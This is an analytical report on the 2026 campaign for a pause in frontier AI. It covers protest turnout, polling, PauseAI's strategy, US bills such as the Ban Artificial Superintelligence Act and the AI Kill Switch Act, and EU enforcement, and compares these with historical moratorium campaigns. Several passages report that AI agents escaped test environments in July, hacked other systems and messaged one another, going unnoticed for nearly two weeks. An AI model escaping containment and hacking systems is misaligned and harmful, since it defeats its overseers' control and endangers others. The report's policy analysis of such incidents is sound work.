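The two October rallies were part of a single national walkout. KQED counted the protesters at OpenAI and reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) gives the figure for SUNY Purchase. If the OpenAI rally was typical, the whole walkout drew about 1,200 people. The rallies in New York and Los Angeles may have been much bigger, so the total could be several times that. Even that turnout would be tiny for a coalition that included national unions and the Women's March. But the organizers had been working together for only about two months and had chosen a Tuesday, when most people were at work or in class.

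Reports differ on how many people joined the London march on 21 November. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds of marchers, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* puts the number near a thousand and says most were young. Even the lower figure probably exceeds the turnout of about 300 at the February protest, which PauseAI had called the largest AI safety protest to date.

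The marchers' demands had also grown. In February they wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. This came fairly close to what the marchers had asked for, though a march of 300 people is unlikely to have prompted it. By November a marcher named Chris told Anadolu that he wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely.

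The London march of 5 December should not count as a protest for a pause. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) describes hundreds of people walking behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to demand regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centers. The organizers' invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* (Pull The Plug), lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage. It calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" but not for a pause in AI. The Stockholm protesters did want a pause on the most advanced systems, according to *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (Techkoll, 2026), which takes its figure of several hundred protesters from the Swedish news service Omni.

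These crowds are very small compared with those of earlier campaigns. The freeze rally of 1982 was at least 750 times the size of the November march. The European campaign against genetically modified crops showed that a movement with small protests can succeed, but it was able to put pressure on supermarkets, and the AI campaigners have not yet found a comparable way to apply pressure.

### What the polls measured

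The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, conducted the most detailed recent poll, interviewing 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Another 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60.

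People who say AI is moving too fast may want a treaty, stricter rules or just a little more time to adjust. CBS News came closer to asking about policy in the poll reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but were also optimistic about what AI could do for science.

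The CBS result supports some kind of restraint but does not show majority support for a pause, because a pause could count as either slowing AI or stopping it. Campaigners can fairly argue that a temporary halt slows AI over the long run, while opponents can just as fairly argue that it stops development for as long as it lasts, which most Americans reject.

The highest figure, 68%, comes from a poll about a specific bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in early September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the result a week later. Few voters can have known much about such a new bill, so most were probably reacting to the pollster's description. A description that mentions a ban on uncontrollable machines is likely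 to get more support than one that mentions lost jobs or a Chinese lead. Voters who liked only the ban on superintelligence may also have said yes to the whole bill.

Wording can change such answers greatly. Support for the nuclear freeze collapsed when pollsters mentioned a Soviet advantage, and questions about an AI pause could mention China in the same way, since Trump argues that a slowdown would help China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that just under half of adults call competition with China a very important goal for AI policy, while about eight in ten say the same about keeping AI under human control. Republicans care more about the competition than Democrats do. Mentioning China would therefore probably reduce support for a pause, especially among Republicans, but support might not collapse as it did for the freeze.

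Even the eight-in-ten figure should be read with caution. People in the AP-NORC poll could call every goal important, and about as many wanted to protect workers. The poll did not include a question about what they would give up to keep AI under control. A pause would force that choice, because it might delay new medicines or slow economic growth.

### How PauseAI expects to win

In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament. Saskia Bricmont, a member who attended, agreed with the campaigners but told them she needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes build their strategy on cases like hers. A politician hears a good briefing about the risk and largely believes it, but does nothing because only the industry, and none of her voters, has raised the subject with her. PauseAI wants to get voters to raise it.

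They think a pause needs five conditions:

1. The public demands it visibly enough that leaders gain by signing.
2. Experts and other influential people mostly agree that it is the responsible choice.
3. Several major powers want it enough to make staying out unattractive.
4. Specialists have a workable plan ready.
5. Campaigners can turn a sudden event into political action before attention fades.

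PauseAI works on the first, third and fifth, and leaves the other two mainly to scientists and to policy groups such as ControlAI. The fifth comes from protest writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe "moments of the whirlwind", when a crisis brings in far more people than a movement normally has. Da Rui and Fournes argue that only a group that already exists can use such a moment, so they put most of their effort into training organizers who will train others. They also built a tool that lets a supporter email a representative in under a minute. They admit that the emails may be unpolished, but say politicians pay more attention to the number of emails than to their quality.

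This fits Knopf's finding that earlier protests helped start negotiations but had little influence over the terms. PauseAI mostly leaves the terms of any agreement to others.

So far PauseAI has gained only attention, the lowest level of influence. Its first coordinated campaign produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, and its German branch briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, a legislator who helped write the EU's AI law, said the EU's code of practice could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability, but this is still only a suggestion.

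Another problem with the strategy is that PauseAI is strongest in Europe, while the American and Chinese governments have the most power over frontier AI. PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote, and in the United States it depends on a separate organization. European governments could press the two powers to negotiate, as other countries did over nuclear tests, but they cannot themselves pause the development of American or Chinese models.

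September 2026 looked very much like the surge of public support PauseAI had prepared for. Two months after tens of thousands of people signed up in Britain, perhaps a thousand marched in London, so at most about one in twenty of the new supporters could have attended. The march was still PauseAI's largest, and some people who stayed at home may have written to their representatives, which is the main thing PauseAI asks of supporters. But signing up on a website shows little commitment, and politicians notice commitment as well as numbers.

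### What the critics say

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who also fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Several of them commented on da Rui and Fournes's article, and one objected to Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US and publicly condemns people who work for AI companies or cooperate with them. He said she had attacked him personally for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and that he would not donate to PauseAI while it shared a name with PauseAI US. Alvaro Cuba, the American group's development director, replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise, so it is useful to tell them that the work is wrong.

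Cuba has a point, as moral pressure may persuade a few researchers to resign. But the events of 2026 suggest that the critic is right about its drawback. The campaign grew fastest when employees of AI companies spoke up, and Irreplaceable now quotes them heavily in its appeals. The landmine campaign similarly benefited when retired generals said that armies could manage without mines. Researchers may be less willing to help a campaign that condemns them personally, even when they agree with it about the danger.

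Another worry is that members of the coalition want different things. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. At the October walkout, protesters at OpenAI held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable promises to defend "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

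A movement whose supporters have different motives can still succeed if one policy satisfies them all. Environmentalists, farmers and shoppers opposed genetically modified crops for different reasons, but all of them got what they wanted when the EU stopped approving the crops. With AI, politicians can satisfy groups separately, for example with lower electricity bills or a law to protect workers, without restricting frontier models. If half the supporters then leave the movement, the people worried about extinction will be campaigning alone again.

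PauseAI has tried to deal with this by requiring its branches to accept a common charter, and the central organization can take away their right to use the name. It says it keeps its distance from general anti-AI sentiment, but it organized the February march with groups that focus on AI's present harms and has since run a campaign that starts from people's fears about their jobs. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come to the march for other reasons ended up supporting a pause at a meeting afterwards. That is encouraging for PauseAI, but people who stay for a meeting after a march are not typical supporters, and the account comes from the event's organizers.

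A related argument is that the industry will take over the movement and use it to get rules that protect the biggest companies. One commenter, who passed on this argument without fully accepting it, cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American agency that was set up to control the railroads but came to serve them. Another replied that this could happen to any regulation, whether or not the public had demanded it. That seems right, so the argument is a weak reason to avoid protest in particular. The nuclear freeze resolution is a more worrying precedent, because its opponents in Congress weakened it before it passed the House.

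The hardest criticism to answer is that public support is shallow. Most voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they could have said the same about several other issues, and they did not have to rank AI against the cost of living.

Voters who care most about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Although 67 percent disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, the Democrats have gained little from it. Until one party promises to slow AI and the other refuses, politicians have little reason to fear losing votes over the issue.

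Some worried people also doubt they can make any difference. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

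## What governments and companies have done about an AI pause

No government has paused frontier AI development, and Congress has never voted on whether to. But the idea has gained support since 2023, when hardly any politician backed it. In September 2026 a senator and a congressman introduced a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, and the heads of several leading AI companies asked for slower progress or more oversight. Security incidents and warnings from inside the companies seem to have contributed more to this change than protests did, although the pause movement supplied some of the language.

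### What followed the 2023 letter

The people who signed the 2023 letter wanted a six-month halt, but governments and companies mostly held meetings instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful models. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

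President Biden went furthest, with an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Governments would probably have held most of these meetings without the letter, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue. But in April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament called for a world summit on AI in response to the letter, parts of which they considered alarmist.

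The companies also promised to stop in certain circumstances. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes three such pledges. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its pledge. He is not a neutral judge, but each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met, so outsiders cannot hold it to the promise.

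On 25 March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The text published by his office quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* to justify the halt.

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cited three AI company leaders to show that even the industry wanted to slow down. In December 2025, Elon Musk of xAI said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, on a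 similar condition. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. By then a poll had found that 68 percent of voters supported it. Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar is a Texas Democrat who leads the party's progressives in the House.

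The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it in two ways. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

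The first definition is much looser than the usual definition of superintelligence, AI that is better than people at almost everything. The best models already match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much office work, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers models already on sale. The sponsors probably don't intend that, since they also wrote a separate, temporary pause for advanced AI. But a court would have to decide what "a broad range" means.

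The bill also lists "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or change its own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for officials to watch for. The difference matters because current models can already deceive people, so a ban would take them off the market, while a warning sign would only lead to an inspection.

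The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about twice that, so this limit is stricter than the one in the 2023 letter and would affect many companies besides the leaders. It would also miss a growing number of capable models each year, as developers learn to match existing models with less computing power.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would depend heavily on the president, who could shorten it by appointing a secretary to write lenient rules within months or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Even officials acting in good faith might need more than a year. Congress set up the Department of Homeland Security in a few months in 2002 and 2003, but mostly by combining existing agencies, whereas an AI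 department would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model. These requirements may matter more than the pause itself, because they would let American officials halt AI by withholding approvals, as European officials did with genetically modified crops.

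Anyone who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Finally, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, work with allies and export controls. The department would have to pursue the agreements with the State Department. The domestic pause would not wait for other countries, and Casar told reporters that some people in the industry objected to this. The bill combines Irreplaceable's demand for a freeze at home with PauseAI's demand for a treaty, but Congress can only tell a president to seek an agreement, not make him want one or make China sign it.

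Employees of the companies the bill would restrict were among its first supporters. The Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, started a petition for the bill.

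Some AI safety campaigners withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### The kill switch and other bills

Steinhauser prefers the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)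 says this power would apply in certain emergencies.

The act provides for halting only particular systems, and only if officials recognize the danger in time. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped in July. A shutdown order would have been little use during that time.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Construction of new data centers | Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI |
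| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | A system that can cause catastrophic harm, if officials order it | Officials allow it to run again |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Development of advanced AI | A new department sets rules |
| The same act | The same | Development of superintelligence | Never |

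Most other federal bills would regulate AI without stopping its development. Senator Adam Schiff has proposed limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has proposed a broad package that includes an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the risk of losing control of them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the FRONTIER Act, which some observers treat as the starting point for a law on frontier AI.

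Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is tougher than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and official approval of the most powerful models. Such a law could stop a company from selling a model, but whether it also slowed development would depend on when companies needed the approval. The agents that escaped in July did so during internal testing, so a law that applied only at release would not have prevented their escape.

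### What the election changed

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Associated Press said it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans.

The sponsors will still have to reintroduce the bill, because bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. Trump could also veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

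The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. With those numbers, even if every Democrat voted for a pause, they would need four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Many Democrats would probably not vote for a pause.

Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that he may have to reconsider because AI rules have support in both parties. Hashim also thinks Trump might sign a strong law, partly because the industry will fight it less hard if a Democrat could win the presidency in 2028. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute,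 expects the threat of a veto to keep any law light. Hashim is right that Trump is unpredictable, but neither he nor Londono predicts a pause.

Democrats are still deciding how to limit AI, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a debate among senators about the fastest way to do it. A few members want to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports a new call for both a ban and a pause, and Sanders has declared AI a national emergency.

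### When companies ask to slow down

In September, Amodei said "we must slow the pace," the clearest call from the head of a leading company. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded by asking for more, including a ban on superintelligence and laws making companies liable for harm. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

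These calls did not produce a halt. As Hassabis and Amodei had both said, a company that stops alone mainly helps its competitors. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break the law even if they mean well. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

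Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

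The suit looks weak, because several executives can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything, and the subscribers would have trouble showing that progress had slowed. But even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from meeting one another. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

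The biologists of 1974 did not have this problem, because they were academics with no product to withhold from customers. AI companies could safely stop together if a law required it, which gives them a respectable reason to ask for one. Less respectably, a pause would protect whichever company was ahead when it began, and companies risk little by asking Congress for rules it is unlikely to pass. Their motives are therefore hard to judge from their statements. A better test would be whether they support a particular bill that would stop their own training runs, as some of their employees have.

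### Trump, Xi and the race

Trump made his opposition plain at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before the bill to ban superintelligence appeared. He again attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead.

Trump accepts some government involvement in AI. The White House expanded its oversight of AI by executive order shortly before June, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). Trump has also been willing to discuss AI with China directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that same week, Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments would start a dialogue and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. When Trump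 and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. He gave no details, and the reported understanding on military AI was just as vague.

A channel for incidents could help the two governments avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit the models either country builds. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would at least be a step towards verification.

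Nothing public suggests that AI protesters caused these talks. The summer's security incidents are a much better explanation for the channel, and Chinese leaders don't have to worry about voters. But American politicians did connect public concern about AI with talks with China. When Khanna called for the agreement with China, he began by saying that Americans were "deeply concerned about the future of AI".

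### What Europe can stop

The European Union has more legal power over AI models than the United States, but it cannot pause them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

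European law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, almost the same threshold as in the Sanders and Casar bill. A company whose model exceeds the threshold in Europe has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it may keep training.

The Commission also cannot repeat the de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops, because companies can sell an AI model until officials find a reason to object. If the Commission blocked a model, Europeans would lose access to it, but the company could keep developing it in California.

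The pause movement had little to do with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models as the technology changed. Incidents seem to be driving the law's enforcement. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the law exempts research, which might put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

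### Voters, insiders and incidents

The best evidence that the public influenced Congress comes from before the July incidents. In June, PYMNTS attributed a surge of Democratic AI bills to pressure from voters worried about jobs, data centers and cyberattacks. Mallory McMorrow, then running for the Senate in Michigan, said that people increasingly raised AI at her events. Schiff thought AI could be "the dominant issue in the next presidential election". In September several possible candidates for that election, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, hurried out plans for AI, which suggests they thought voters cared about it.

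That shows voters' influence, which is different from the pause movement's. The people who spoke to McMorrow may have wanted cheaper electricity or the tax she had proposed on AI companies. PYMNTS also traced much of the momentum in Congress to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over weapons and surveillance, which had nothing to do with protest.

The election is uncertain evidence too. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", and Steinhauser said that people were calling it the "AI election". But Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agrees that it was rarely the main issue. Sanders and Steinhauser want Congress to act, which gives them a reason to claim a mandate. Hashim's doubt is more convincing because he also wants strong laws.

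The evidence suggests that the incidents led Sanders to propose the pause itself. In March he proposed to halt only the construction of data centers, although he already knew the 2023 letter well enough to quote it. Less than two months after the July escape, he proposed to halt the development of AI. His announcement of the bill describes the escaped agents at length and quotes their messages to one another, but mentions no march, petition or poll. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observes that he must believe there is an audience for tougher policy, so public opinion probably made the decision easier.

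The protests also came at the wrong time to explain the bill. About 300 people had marched in London in February, and Irreplaceable had existed for only a few weeks when Sanders made his announcement. Irreplaceable's national walkout and PauseAI's largest march both came later. The September warnings from AI company staff also came too late to prompt Sanders to write the bill, though they helped him defend it.

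Campaigners can reply that Congress could have responded to the July escape with stricter cybersecurity rules and left the training of new models alone. Sanders could propose a pause because the Future of Life Institute and others had spent three years asking for one, and his March bill shows where he got the wording. This is a good argument, and the movement probably had some influence on what the September bill contained. Most of that influence came from open letters by well-known scientists and executives, and rather little came from street protests.

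A stronger demand can also make weaker ones look reasonable. Shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security would have sounded extreme in 2023, but Steinhauser can now support them as part of the moderate position. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill six weeks before Sanders announced his proposed ban, so the ban did not create that position. It could still help their bill pass by making it the milder option for nervous legislators. That would be a partial concession to campaigners, because the government could shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency but companies could continue training its successor.

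## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In less than four years, the demand for an AI pause has gone from an open letter to a bill in Congress, but it has not produced a binding rule. Six of the eight other campaigns did get one. Only some of those six could point to visible victims, and their opponents ranged from a university to the Soviet military. They won fastest where officials could stop the activity by refusing permission, and no campaign got a treaty in under six years.

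### Nine cases side by side

Years in the table run from the first organized demand to the first major binding rule, or to December 2026 if there is none. Some entries, such as the cost of stopping, are rough judgments.

| Case | Demand | Who led | Visible harm | Cost of stopping | Who had to agree | Checking compliance | What became binding | Years to a rule | What stayed legal | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
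| Gene splicing, 1970s | Defer risky experiments | Biologists, then Cambridge residents | None | Low | A few laboratories, one city council | Fairly easy | Conditions on federal grants, Cambridge ordinance | 2 to 3 | Most of the research | In Cambridge, yes; federal rules loosened |
| Nuclear tests, 1954–63 | End all tests | Scientists, peace groups, foreign governments | Fallout in milk | Low, as tests could go underground | Three governments | Easy in the air, hard underground | Treaty against tests in air, water and space | 9 | Underground tests | Yes |
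| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | Stop adding to both arsenals | Peace groups | No new victims | High | Two superpowers | Easy for missiles, hard for warheads | No freeze | Never | Almost everything | No rule |
| Nuclear tests since 1985 | End all tests | Kazakh and American protesters, Gorbachev | Radioactive leaks | Fell over time | Each nuclear power | Easy for large tests | Kazakh closure, US law of 1992 | 2 in Kazakhstan, 7 in the US | Simulations, building weapons | So far, mostly by choice |
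| Landmines | Total ban | Expert groups, Canada and its allies | Amputees | Low for most signatories | Any 40 countries | Fairly easy | Treaty of 1997 | 6 | Antitank mines | Mostly; five countries left |
| GM crops in Europe | No GM crops or food | Environmental and consumer groups | None | Low for shoppers, high for seed companies | A blocking minority, and the Commission | Easy | National bans, then labelling rules | 1 to the bans, 7 to the labels | Imported animal feed | The halt lasted over 5 years |
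| Autonomous weapons | Treaty to keep humans in control | Expert groups, Austria | Few known victims | High and rising | 128 countries, by consensus | Hard | Nothing | 13 so far | Whatever the law of war allows | No rule |
| Data centers | Halt new sites | Residents | Bills, noise, pollution | Low for a town | One council, or local voters | Easy | Local moratoria, New York's order | Under 1 | Existing sites, AI itself | Too early to tell |
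| AI pause | Halt advanced AI until it is safe | Campaigners, researchers | Security breaches | Very high | Congress and the president; China too for a treaty | Untested | Nothing | Nearly 4 so far | Everything | No rule |

### Which conditions fit

Visible harm helps a campaign, but campaigns can win without it. All four campaigns that could point to obvious damage (from fallout, the Kazakh tests, landmines and data centers) got a binding rule. Opponents of gene splicing and GM crops also got rules, although nobody could show that either had hurt anyone. Visible harm also seems to influence which part of a demand governments meet, as in 1963, when they dealt with fallout but not underground tests.

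Allies inside government come closest to being necessary. Every campaign that won a treaty or a national law had them, though partly by definition, since someone in office has to sign. The main exception is Ohio, where residents used petitions to write limits on data centers into city charters. But allies are not enough, since the freeze had two prominent senators and the campaign against autonomous weapons has Austria. The most useful allies could act without persuading many colleagues. Lloyd Axworthy could invite other governments to sign a landmine treaty, while Bernie Sanders can only introduce a bill and look for votes.

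Most of the successful campaigns targeted something that had a substitute. Governments could test underground, and supermarkets could buy ordinary soya. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) gives another example, the campaign against CFCs, chemicals in aerosol cans and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. DuPont, a leading producer, came to support the 1987 treaty limiting them after it realized that global rules would create a market for the alternatives it could make. Harrison saw no obvious substitute for frontier AI models. Most users would have one, since a pause on new models would leave the current ones on sale, but AI companies and armies would have more to lose because they are counting on the next model. Substitutes can also work against campaigners, because they often let the activity continue in another form. Forsberg designed the freeze to cover nearly everything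 for that reason, which made it harder to pass.

The evidence for making a narrow demand comes mostly from the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1983 the campaigners got the House to pass a broad resolution that stopped nothing, but in 1986 the House voted to cut off most of the money for nuclear tests, which would have limited testing. These votes make a better comparison than most in the table because the activists, the president and many of the legislators were the same. However, the campaign against fallout demanded an end to all testing and still got a narrow treaty. A campaign can therefore make a broad demand, provided that governments can separate out a smaller part and grant it.

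A forum without a veto matters most when many countries have to agree. The landmine treaty succeeded after its supporters left a conference that worked by consensus, while the talks on autonomous weapons still work by consensus. The three governments that made the 1963 test ban treaty each had a veto, but by then all three wanted a deal. Campaigners against GM crops instead relied on a veto, because a minority of governments could block approvals.

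Rivals seem to need a way to detect violations before they agree to stop. The 1963 nuclear test treaty covered only tests that were easy to detect, and better seismometers helped make the 1996 treaty possible. A campaign that wants one government to act alone doesn't need a way to detect violations by rivals. The campaign against gene splicing in Cambridge, for example, did not depend on knowing whether laboratories in Moscow were doing the same work.

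Powerful groups that stand to lose from a moratorium do not always defeat it. Monsanto lost in Europe, and the Soviet military lost in Kazakhstan. The AI industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centers, but it has done much better with the president. On 29 September 2026 the heads of major AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Groups that stand to lose seem to have the least influence where many small bodies decide, and the most where they have to persuade only a president or a few generals.

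An ally with the power to act, or a public vote that can take the ally's place, seems nearly necessary for a moratorium campaign to succeed. When rivals have to stop together, a way to detect violations also seems necessary. The other conditions seem helpful but not necessary.

Even those conclusions are shaky. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and nine cases can show at most nine of them. If none of the seven had any effect, and each was present or absent at random, there would still be an almost even chance that at least one matched the outcome in seven or more of the nine cases. The cases also overlap, since three are about nuclear weapons and involve some of the same people. And a cost is easy to classify as "low" when you already know that the government accepted it.

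### Harrison's estimates

*Efficacy of AI Activism*, which Harrison wrote alongside the study of GM crops, tries to estimate the counterfactual influence of several protest campaigns, giving ranges in percentage points. Harrison looked for technologies that resembled AI in who was developing them and why people wanted to stop them, and spent two to four hours reading about each.

| Outcome | Influence of protest |
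|---|---|
| British climate policy becomes stricter, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Harvard cancels an experiment in dimming sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe halts approvals of GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| Nuclear treaties follow | 5 to 15 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| British scientists cancel a similar sunlight experiment | 10 to 30 |
| Countries ban CFCs at home, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
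| International rules on CFCs become stricter, from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden abandons its plan for a nuclear bomb | 1 to 15 |

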